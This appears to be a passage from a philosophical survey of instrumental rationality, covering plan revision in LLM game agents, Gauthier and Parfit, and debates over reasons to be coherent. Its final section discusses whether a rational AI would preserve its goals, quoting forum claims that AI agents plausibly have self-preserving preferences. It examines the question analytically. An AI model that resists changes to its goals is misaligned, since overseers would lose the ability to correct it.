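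When told to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never. So the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games of Crafter in which the larger model had planned at varying intervals, then learned by trial and error, with rewards for progress in the game. Both stages were necessary. A model that could choose when to plan but skipped the first stage did worse than one that never planned, while the model trained in both stages did better than one trained the same way without plans.

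The trained model also slightly outscored the untrained 70B model, by 0.387 to 0.379, while writing 85 per cent less text. Some of this performance must come from practice at the game rather than better timing. Comparing the model before and after the second stage, with another language model as judge, gives more direct evidence about timing. The share of plans it completed rose from 16 to 20 per cent, and the share it dropped for good reason rose from 35 to 41 per cent. These gains are modest and depend on the judge being right about which reasons were good.

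When the researchers penalized the model more for writing plans, it planned less but played almost as well. They think it had absorbed some of the planning into its ordinary choice of actions, something like a habit. Written plans were still useful because people could replace them with their own. When a person wrote the plans, the trained model finished the game by collecting diamonds, which it never did alone.

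A robot's surroundings keep changing while it plans and acts. *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, a 2026 survey, treats when to replan as an open problem. Many robots now choose a whole series of movements at once, which makes their motion smoother but slows their reactions if something slips. Replanning after every small movement takes a lot of computation and makes a robot hesitate. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) adds that replanning gets slower as a task goes on, because the model has to read an ever longer record of observations, failures and messages from other agents. It proposes a controller that decides at each opportunity whether to call the planner, and limits how much text and time the planner may use.

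### Repairing a plan or starting again

Besides keeping or reconsidering a plan, an agent can repair the part that has broken. In the preprint *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, venture investor Tewari (2026) works out when each is best. He cites a recent benchmark in which travel-planning agents faced disruptions such as cancelled bookings, and no single strategy always worked best.

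In his model, repair takes more effort the more of the plan is damaged, and the result is somewhat worse than a new plan. Replanning takes a fixed amount of effort but changes more of the plan. Every change also causes a loss if other people have relied on the old plan. In an illustrative example, a disruption has damaged a share $d$ of a plan's ten steps. Repairing the plan takes effort worth $10d$, makes the plan worse by another $10d$ and changes $4d$ steps. Making a new plan takes effort worth 8 and changes 7 steps.

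- If nobody relies on the plan, repair costs 20$d$ in all and replanning costs 8, so the agent should repair the plan when less than 40 per cent of it is damaged.
- If each changed step costs 1 because others rely on it, repair costs 24$d$ and replanning costs 15. The agent should now repair the plan up to 62.5 per cent.
- If planning then becomes free, replanning still costs 7, and the agent should repair the plan up to about 29 per cent.
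- If planning is free and nobody relies on the plan, the agent should replan however slight the damage.

The damage from a disruption depends on how the plan's steps are connected. In a ten-step plan where each step depends on the one before, a failure at a random step affects 5.5 steps on average, including the one that failed. If the plan consists of two separate chains of five steps, the average is 3, and if all the steps are independent, it is 1. A trip in which every booking depends on the previous flight is therefore much more likely to need replanning than a list of unrelated errands.

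Tewari concludes that as language models make planning easier, the only reason left to keep a plan will be that others depend on it. This follows from his model, but the model assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same. Even if a diner who decided to stop at one glass of wine can reconsider without effort, and nobody else cares what she drinks, she still has a reason to keep her plan, because the preference that would guide a new plan will be gone by bedtime.

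### Costly thinking and ideal reasoners

For the cautious agent in Tileworld, working out the best act at every step is indirectly self-defeating, in Parfit's terms. The agent fills fewer holes because it tries so hard to choose the right one. But this gives no reason to doubt instrumental rationality, which does not require an agent to deliberate at every step. Deliberating is itself an act that uses time and other resources. If the agent would achieve its ends better by deliberating less, then instrumental rationality tells it to deliberate less. The same is true of a language model that does its task badly because it plans too often.

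The cases that troubled Gauthier are different because they do not depend on how long anyone's thinking takes or how good it is. If thinking took no time and never went wrong, the cautious agent in Tileworld would do at least as well as the bold one, but Anna would still end up with 5.

So experiments on bold and cautious agents cannot settle the dispute between Gauthier and Parfit. The experiments show that limited agents need stable plans, which both philosophers could accept. Their dispute is about agents without such limits.

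### Changed circumstances and changed standpoints

When a hole vanishes, the Tileworld agent learns something it did not know when it made its plan, but Anna learns nothing new when Ben has brought in her harvest, since everything has gone as she hoped. Only the time from which she judges her plan has changed, and Gauthier admitted that no account of reasons could entirely avoid that change.

The passing of time can still be a reason to check a plan. Paglieri and colleagues note that plans tend to become less useful as the world changes, so the longer an agent has gone without checking, the more likely it is that something has changed. On this reasoning, time matters only as evidence that circumstances have changed.

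One way to tell the two grounds apart is to ask what would have happened if the agent had included the exception in its plan from the start. An agent can usually make an exception for a change in circumstances without losing the benefit of having the plan, but it would have lost that benefit by making one for a change in standpoint. For example, a plan to fill a hole unless the hole vanishes is better than a plan to fill it regardless. But if Anna had offered to help Ben unless he had already helped her, he would have stayed at home. Similarly, the woman with the toxin could not have become rich by intending to drink it unless the money had already arrived.

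Some cases fall under both descriptions. If Anna gives the risky assurance in Gauthier's example and then has bad luck, she has learned something new about her circumstances. But Ben will not help her if her assurance has an exception for bad luck. Anyone designing a filter override for Anna would have to decide in advance whether bad luck should trigger it, and Ben would help only if it did not.

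## Whether there is any reason to be instrumentally rational

Gauthier and Parfit disagree about what Anna should do once Ben has brought in her crop, but both judge by what would serve her aims, and both assume she has reason to serve them. Other philosophers have asked where that reason comes from, and some have concluded that merely having an end does not give someone a reason to take the means to it.

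Whether there is any reason to be instrumentally rational is a question about what an agent ought to do each time it has an end. A different question, easily confused with this one, is whether it is good, for the agent or for others, that the agent tends to take the means to its ends. A tendency can be good to have even if it sometimes leads to a worse result, just as a good memory is worth having even if it would sometimes be better to forget a grievance.

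### Narrow and wide requirements

Suppose a man has decided to murder his uncle and believes that he will succeed only if he now intends to buy poison. If he doesn't intend to buy it, he is incoherent. Philosophers have stated the requirement he violates in two ways. Let $I(E)$ stand for intending the end, $I(M)$ for intending the means, $B$ for believing that one will achieve the end only if one now intends the means, and $O$ for "one ought to make it the case that":

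$$\text{Narrow form:}\quad \bigl[I(E)\wedge B\bigr]\rightarrow O\bigl[I(M)\bigr]$$

$$\text{Wide form:}\quad O\bigl[\,(I(E)\wedge B)\rightarrow I(M)\,\bigr]$$

According to the narrow form, the man ought to intend to buy poison, because he has the plan and the belief. Yesterday he had no reason to buy any, so he seems to have given himself one just by deciding to kill somebody. This bootstrapping problem led Bratman to deny that intentions are ordinary reasons. Weakening "ought" to "has some reason" doesn't help much. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, holds that a plan to kill an innocent person is no reason to buy poison, not even a weak one outweighed by the reasons against murder.

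The wide form, which the philosopher John Broome did much to develop, applies to the whole combination of intentions and belief. The man can comply by intending to buy poison, giving up the murder, or ceasing to believe that he needs poison. So it doesn't follow from his plan that he ought to buy any. The wide form also solves a puzzle about belief. If believing something were a reason to believe whatever it entails, every belief would be a reason for itself, because every proposition entails itself.

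The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses the objection that the wide form of the requirement treats every way of satisfying it as equally good. A woman who intends to catch an early train and believes she must set an alarm can sensibly set it or give up on the train, but talking herself out of the belief would be wishful thinking. The objection is fairly mild, because the requirement could rule out only the faulty combination of attitudes, while a separate requirement to follow the evidence explains why she shouldn't drop the belief. Brunero works with the wide form in his book *Instrumental Rationality* (2020), though he thinks it needs some refinement.

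A more serious problem is that some people can't give up their ends. Suppose the man is so obsessed that he can't drop his plan or his belief. Then he can comply only by intending to buy poison. If people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought to do, he ought to intend to buy it, which is the conclusion the wide form was meant to avoid.

Raz thinks the wide form produces much the same conclusion even when the man can change his mind. He argues in these steps:

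1. Suppose the man has a reason either to give up the murder or to buy poison.
2. A reason favours whatever would count as conforming to it.
3. If he buys poison, he conforms to this reason.
4. So he has a reason to buy poison.

The obvious reply is a familiar counterexample. Someone who ought to post a letter can do so only if she posts it or burns it, so perhaps she ought to post it or burn it. But she surely has no reason to burn it. Raz avoids this counterexample by denying that a reason to post the letter is also a reason to post it or burn it. A defender of the wide form could instead accept step 4 and say that the reason to buy poison is so heavily outweighed that mentioning it sounds absurd. But if we can say that about a murderer, the narrow form, stated in terms of reasons, never faced much of a problem.

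### Reasons that come from the end's value

Raz holds that reasons to take the means to an end come from the end's value, whether or not anyone has adopted that end. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career, and feeding her two-year-old child isn't one of her ends. She still has reason to feed the child, and therefore to buy food. A murderer's end has no value, so he has no reason to take the means to it.

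This leaves open what is wrong with people who don't take the means to their ends. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a certain car and knows that she must make an offer, but says she has no intention of ever making one. Whether or not she should buy the car, she has what Raz calls "an executive defect in the agent". Her capacity to respond to what she sees as reasons isn't working properly, and this makes her less effective as an agent. The murderer who never gets round to buying poison has the same defect. By luck, it leaves everyone better off, but he deserves no credit for that.

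Raz then argues that there is no distinct instrumental rationality. A teacher who believes she ought to care about teaching well, but can't bring herself to, is weak-willed about an end. If she does care but doesn't write the comments she thinks her students need, she is weak-willed about a means. She falls short of the same standard in both cases. Similarly, indecision can prevent people from adopting ends as well as from pursuing them.

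He allows that adopting an end can affect a person's reasons in one way. If someone is trying to run a marathon every day in August, running one on the 20th matters much more to her than it would to someone who just wants to know what it feels like. But her goal makes this difference only because it is worth pursuing in the first place.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if incoherence were only a malfunction, it would be hard to explain why it seems to demand a response. Telling someone that her eyesight is poor assesses how well she is functioning without giving her a mistake to correct. But when someone tells the woman that she will never own the car unless she makes an offer, she is likely to feel that she must change her mind about something.

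### Kolodny and Kiesewetter

Niko Kolodny tries to explain that feeling without admitting any reason to be coherent. In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), he gives several grounds for denying there is one. He thinks some rational requirements are narrow, so a reason to comply with them would lead to bootstrapping. He also finds it unclear what the reason would be, and he notes that people don't normally treat coherence as a reason. If the woman makes an offer, for example, she does it to get the car, not to make her attitudes coherent.

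According to Kolodny, rationality governs how people respond to their own beliefs about reasons. If the woman thinks she has conclusive reason to make an offer, someone who tells her it would be irrational not to make one is only pointing out what she already thinks. The pressure she feels seems to her to come from the reason she believes she has. But she may be wrong about that reason, so the authority of rationality is only apparent.

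Kolodny's account fits the car buyer well, but it has trouble with people who become coherent against their own judgement. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss, believes she must poison the office coffee to do it, and knows she ought to give up the plan. If she forms the intention to poison the coffee, she does something terrible and violates her own view of her reasons. Yet she seems to have met some requirement, since her means now match her end, and Kolodny's account doesn't identify any requirement she has met. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* also rejects the account, and sketches an alternative on which rationality has real authority.

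Benjamin Kiesewetter thinks that rationality does have authority, but that its authority comes entirely from reasons for particular attitudes. In *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), he argues that there are no separate requirements of coherence, and that incoherence matters because it guarantees that the agent has failed to respond correctly to the reasons available to her. The murderer, for example, has an end he should not have.

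This is harder to maintain when an end is optional. Suppose a shopper may take either of two equally good cans of beans. She intends to take the left one and believes that she must reach for it, but doesn't intend to reach. She did nothing wrong in intending to take that can, and she isn't required to reach for it, since she could take the other. It isn't obvious which of her attitudes conflicts with her reasons.

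One answer is that her intention to take the left can has become pointless. If she can tell that she doesn't intend to reach, she has evidence that she won't get the can. Keeping the intention uses a little attention and achieves nothing, so she has more reason to drop it than to keep it while not intending to reach. This answer is ingenious, but it assumes that people can always tell what they don't intend. A person who has overlooked the need to reach seems incoherent too.

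The answer also doesn't explain what people achieve by becoming coherent in the wrong way. Suppose a man ought to visit his sick mother and ought to book a ticket, and he intends to visit her but not to book. He then gives up the intention to visit. He is now coherent, and many philosophers think he has satisfied some requirement, although his reasons counted against giving up the visit. Kiesewetter could deny that the man has satisfied any genuine requirement, but this will not convince people who think his new state is better in one respect.

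### Attempts to find the missing reason

Broome thinks that coherence is a genuine requirement of rationality, but he came to leave open whether people have any reason to do what rationality requires. *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?*, which argues that there are such reasons, describes him as moving from opposing Kolodny's conclusion to nearly accepting it. His caution is reasonable, because one can know the rules of a system, such as the chess rule against moving a rook diagonally, without knowing whether anyone should follow them. But Kiesewetter finds it unclear what a requirement of rationality could be if people might have no reason to comply with it. Calling someone irrational sounds like criticism, while telling a child he has moved the rook wrongly need not.

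Wallace tries to explain the incoherence through the agent's beliefs. On his view, intending something involves believing that it is possible. If the car buyer knows that she doesn't intend to make an offer, and that she can't buy the car without intending to make one, then her beliefs imply that she can't buy it. But because she intends to buy it, she also believes that she can. Her incoherence would then be an ordinary inconsistency among beliefs. Raz replies that this inconsistency results from what is wrong with her and doesn't cause it. False beliefs about what is possible usually do harm by leading people to waste effort, but the car buyer's problem is that she is making no effort to buy the car.

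Brunero explains what is defective about the car buyer's combination of attitudes without reducing intentions to beliefs. She believes she must intend to make an offer to buy the car, but she doesn't intend to make one. If her belief is true, she won't buy the car, so her intention to buy it will fail. If she does buy it, her belief was false. Her attitudes therefore can't all succeed, where a belief succeeds by being true and an intention by being carried out. This explanation applies whatever the end is, but it doesn't obviously give anyone a reason to repair the defect. It is hard to see why the murderer should care that his intention will fail, since it ought to fail.

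Others have proposed reasons that would apply to the murderer too. The philosopher Jonathan Way argues that people waste mental resources when they monitor their progress towards an end but won't take the means to it. Bratman argues that coherence is part of governing oneself, and that people have an intrinsic reason to govern themselves. The murderer would then have some reason to be coherent, but much stronger reasons not to kill anyone.

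Both proposals offer reasons that can be outweighed, but incoherence seems to violate a requirement every time. If the murderer gains a lot by being muddled, the small saving in attention doesn't explain why he is still irrational. Self-government is a more important good, but losing a little of it on one occasion usually doesn't matter much. Lisa Bastian's *The Normativity of Rationality: An Imperfect Duty to Be Coherent* (2025) treats the duty to be coherent as imperfect. Imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, traditionally leave people some freedom about when to fulfil them. Treating the duty this way makes it easier to explain why coherence matters, but leaves unexplained what is wrong with each lapse.

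Alex Worsnip argues that when a combination of attitudes is incoherent, we have a reason to treat it as off-limits in deliberation. The car buyer shouldn't treat intending to buy the car without intending to make an offer as one of her options, but this implies nothing about whether she should buy it. Worsnip says she has this reason because it is simply fitting to deliberate this way. That may be true, but it won't persuade anyone who already doubts that coherence matters.

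### Whether anyone could refuse

A different strategy is to argue that nobody can reject instrumental rationality. In "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that part of willing an end is committing oneself to taking the means to it. Someone who says he is determined to get fit, but does nothing about it and sees no conflict, doesn't have getting fit as an end and only wishes he were fit. Someone who rejected instrumental rationality altogether would have no ends, and so would not really be an agent.

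Korsgaard doesn't think this makes instrumental rationality self-sufficient. She argues that an end can't require anything of a person unless the person thinks there is something to be said for it. This is close to Raz's view that goals affect people's reasons only if the goals are worth pursuing, although Korsgaard, unlike Raz, traces that worth to the agent's own will.

Her argument supports a requirement to be coherent much of the time, but not on every occasion. The car buyer remains an agent while she dithers about the car, just as a person who contradicts himself once still has beliefs. If only a general collapse of coherence would threaten the buyer's agency, she doesn't need to avoid this one lapse to keep it.

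James Dreier reaches a related conclusion in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997). He adapts a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to accept the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion, but the tortoise still refuses. This could go on for ever, because the tortoise won't apply the rule of inference, and adding premises doesn't change that.

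If someone refuses to take the means to her ends, persuading her to adopt the end of being instrumentally rational won't help, because she won't take the means to that end either. Dreier concludes that instrumental rationality has a special status, because without it a person couldn't have, or at least couldn't act on, any reason. The philosopher Peter Railton adds that someone who asks "Why should I be practically rational?" is usually asking whether it would advance her ends, so she is already committed to the standard she is questioning.

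This shows that instrumental rationality can't be just one more end. It may instead be a capacity that the sceptic has and uses. But she can still ask why she should use it, just as someone able to hold a grudge can ask why she should hold one.

David Enoch made the best-known objection to arguments of this kind in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent without accepting certain requirements. Enoch's sceptic replies that she is happy to be a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but doesn't accept those requirements, and asks why she should care about being an agent. Similarly, even if trying to checkmate one's opponent is part of playing chess, this gives someone a reason to try only if they have a reason to play.

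Defenders of Korsgaard's approach reply that people can't opt out of agency the way they can decline to play a game. Only agents ask for a reason and wait for an answer before acting, so no one can ask from outside agency. This seems correct, and it makes Enoch's sceptic odd. But being unable to leave a chessboard wouldn't by itself give someone a reason to win. The reply shows that people can't help being more or less instrumentally rational and can't coherently decide to stop altogether, but not that they have a reason to avoid any particular failure.

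### The argument from advantage

Outside philosophy, most people would say that one should be instrumentally rational because it pays. Set out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. An agent that takes the best means to its ends achieves them better.
2. An agent ought to be however it would best achieve its ends.
3. So an agent ought to take the best means to its ends.

The second step is itself an instrumental standard, under which an agent should treat its own character as a means to its ends. So the argument can't persuade anyone who doubts that having an end is a reason to promote it. It could still reassure someone who already accepts the standard, since a standard would be more worrying if it implied that agents shouldn't follow it.

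But the standard does sometimes recommend against itself, when the first step is false. Suppose that in a year an agent makes 100 ordinary choices and has 10 dealings like the farmers'. Taking the best means is worth 1 in each ordinary choice, and being careless is worth 0.5. In each dealing, an agent that others can see is trustworthy gets 8, and any other agent gets 5.

| Kind of agent | Ordinary choices | Dealings | Total |
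|---|---|---|---|
| Careless and untrustworthy | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Careless but trustworthy | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Maximises act by act | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Maximises, but always returns help | 100 | 80 | 180 |

On these numbers, maximising act by act is better than being careless, but making an exception for people who have helped is better still. With 40 such dealings instead of 10, even the careless but trustworthy agent would do better than the one that maximises act by act, by 370 to 300. So the argument supports having whatever character has the best results in the agent's circumstances, and that character might include false beliefs about rationality, as with Parfit's self-effacing theories.

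Gauthier would call the agent in the last row instrumentally rational, while Parfit would call the agent usefully irrational. We can't tell from the totals who is right because, as Kagan pointed out, a belief about rationality can be useful without being true.

It is even less clear that means-end coherence is beneficial. A person who has a worthwhile end but isn't taking the means can restore coherence by giving up the end, and someone who gave up all her ends would be perfectly coherent. Kolodny therefore doubts that a disposition to be coherent makes people more likely, over the long run, to do what they have reason to do. Whether it does depends on how they tend to resolve their conflicts. Most people who intend to see a dentist probably do better if noticing a conflict makes them phone for an appointment, but the benefit comes from how they resolve the conflict rather than from coherence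 itself.

Whether an agent's instrumental rationality is good for others depends mostly on the agent's ends. For example, a murderer who plans well is more dangerous than one who plans badly. Raz can still say that the capacity for rational agency is valuable, because people can't deserve credit for the good they do unless they can do it on purpose. But then the value of using that capacity well depends on what people use it for.

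### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

An agent may be able to become coherent by dropping an end, but writers on artificial intelligence have often assumed that instrumental rationality sometimes forbids this. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, people can predict some of what a superintelligent machine would pursue without knowing its ultimate goals, because certain things are useful for achieving almost any goal. Keeping its goals unchanged is supposed to be one of them, since a machine that drops a goal is less likely to achieve it.

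Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that this part of the thesis is false. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. But abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has. While the agent had the goal, it may have been doing everything the goal required. Once it has abandoned the goal, it no longer has an end that keeping the goal would serve.

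This seems right for means-end coherence. If a man loses interest in stamp collecting overnight, there is no moment when he both wanted to complete his collection and refused to do what he thought necessary.

The case is less clear when the agent deliberately arranges the change. Suppose a machine wants there to be as many trees as possible, and can plant ten a year for ten years. It could press a button that would make it care only about counting trees, which it would do extremely well. When it decides whether to press the button, it still wants trees, and pressing it would mean 100 fewer of them. Pressing it therefore looks like a simple failure to serve an end the machine has at the time.

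Online replies to the argument are mostly about this point. In a discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader suspected that the dispute was only about the word "goal". He was worried about machines that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that would make him enjoy killing, because he cared whether he would kill people, not just about acting on whatever he wanted at the time.

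Another comment quoted on the same forum puts this mathematically. It suggests that artificial agents will plausibly have preferences that preserve themselves, such as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Bigr]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $V_{t_0}$ is how the agent values states at the present time, $t_0$. The agent uses its present values to judge the whole future, including any period when its values might be different. The machine would then score pressing the button at 0 trees and not pressing it at 100. If it instead judged each year by the values it would have that year, replacing $V_{t_0}$ with $V_t$, it might well press the button, since it would be so much better at counting. The comment adds that people are likely to build self-preserving agents, because humans are roughly like this and current systems seem to be a bit like this too.

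These replies limit what follows from the claim that means-rationality as such permits abandoning a goal, but they don't refute it. An agent with the self-preserving preferences keeps its goals because of what it values, and an equally rational agent might value something else. Predicting whether a machine will protect its goals requires knowing whether those goals concern the future and whether the machine would have to choose to change them. If both are true, expected utility theory gives it the usual reason not to change them.

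The same distinction applies to Anna. When MacIntosh advises her to start wanting to repay Ben, he recommends the change as a means to what she already wants, so he needs a standard that ranks changes of preference by how well they serve her present ends. If she stopped caring about her harvest, she would violate no instrumental requirement, and Ben's refusal to help would no longer frustrate any of her ends. Whether she ought to keep caring about the harvest depends on its value. On Raz's account, Annabel can't escape her reason to buy food by giving up the end of feeding her child, because that reason never depended on her having the end.
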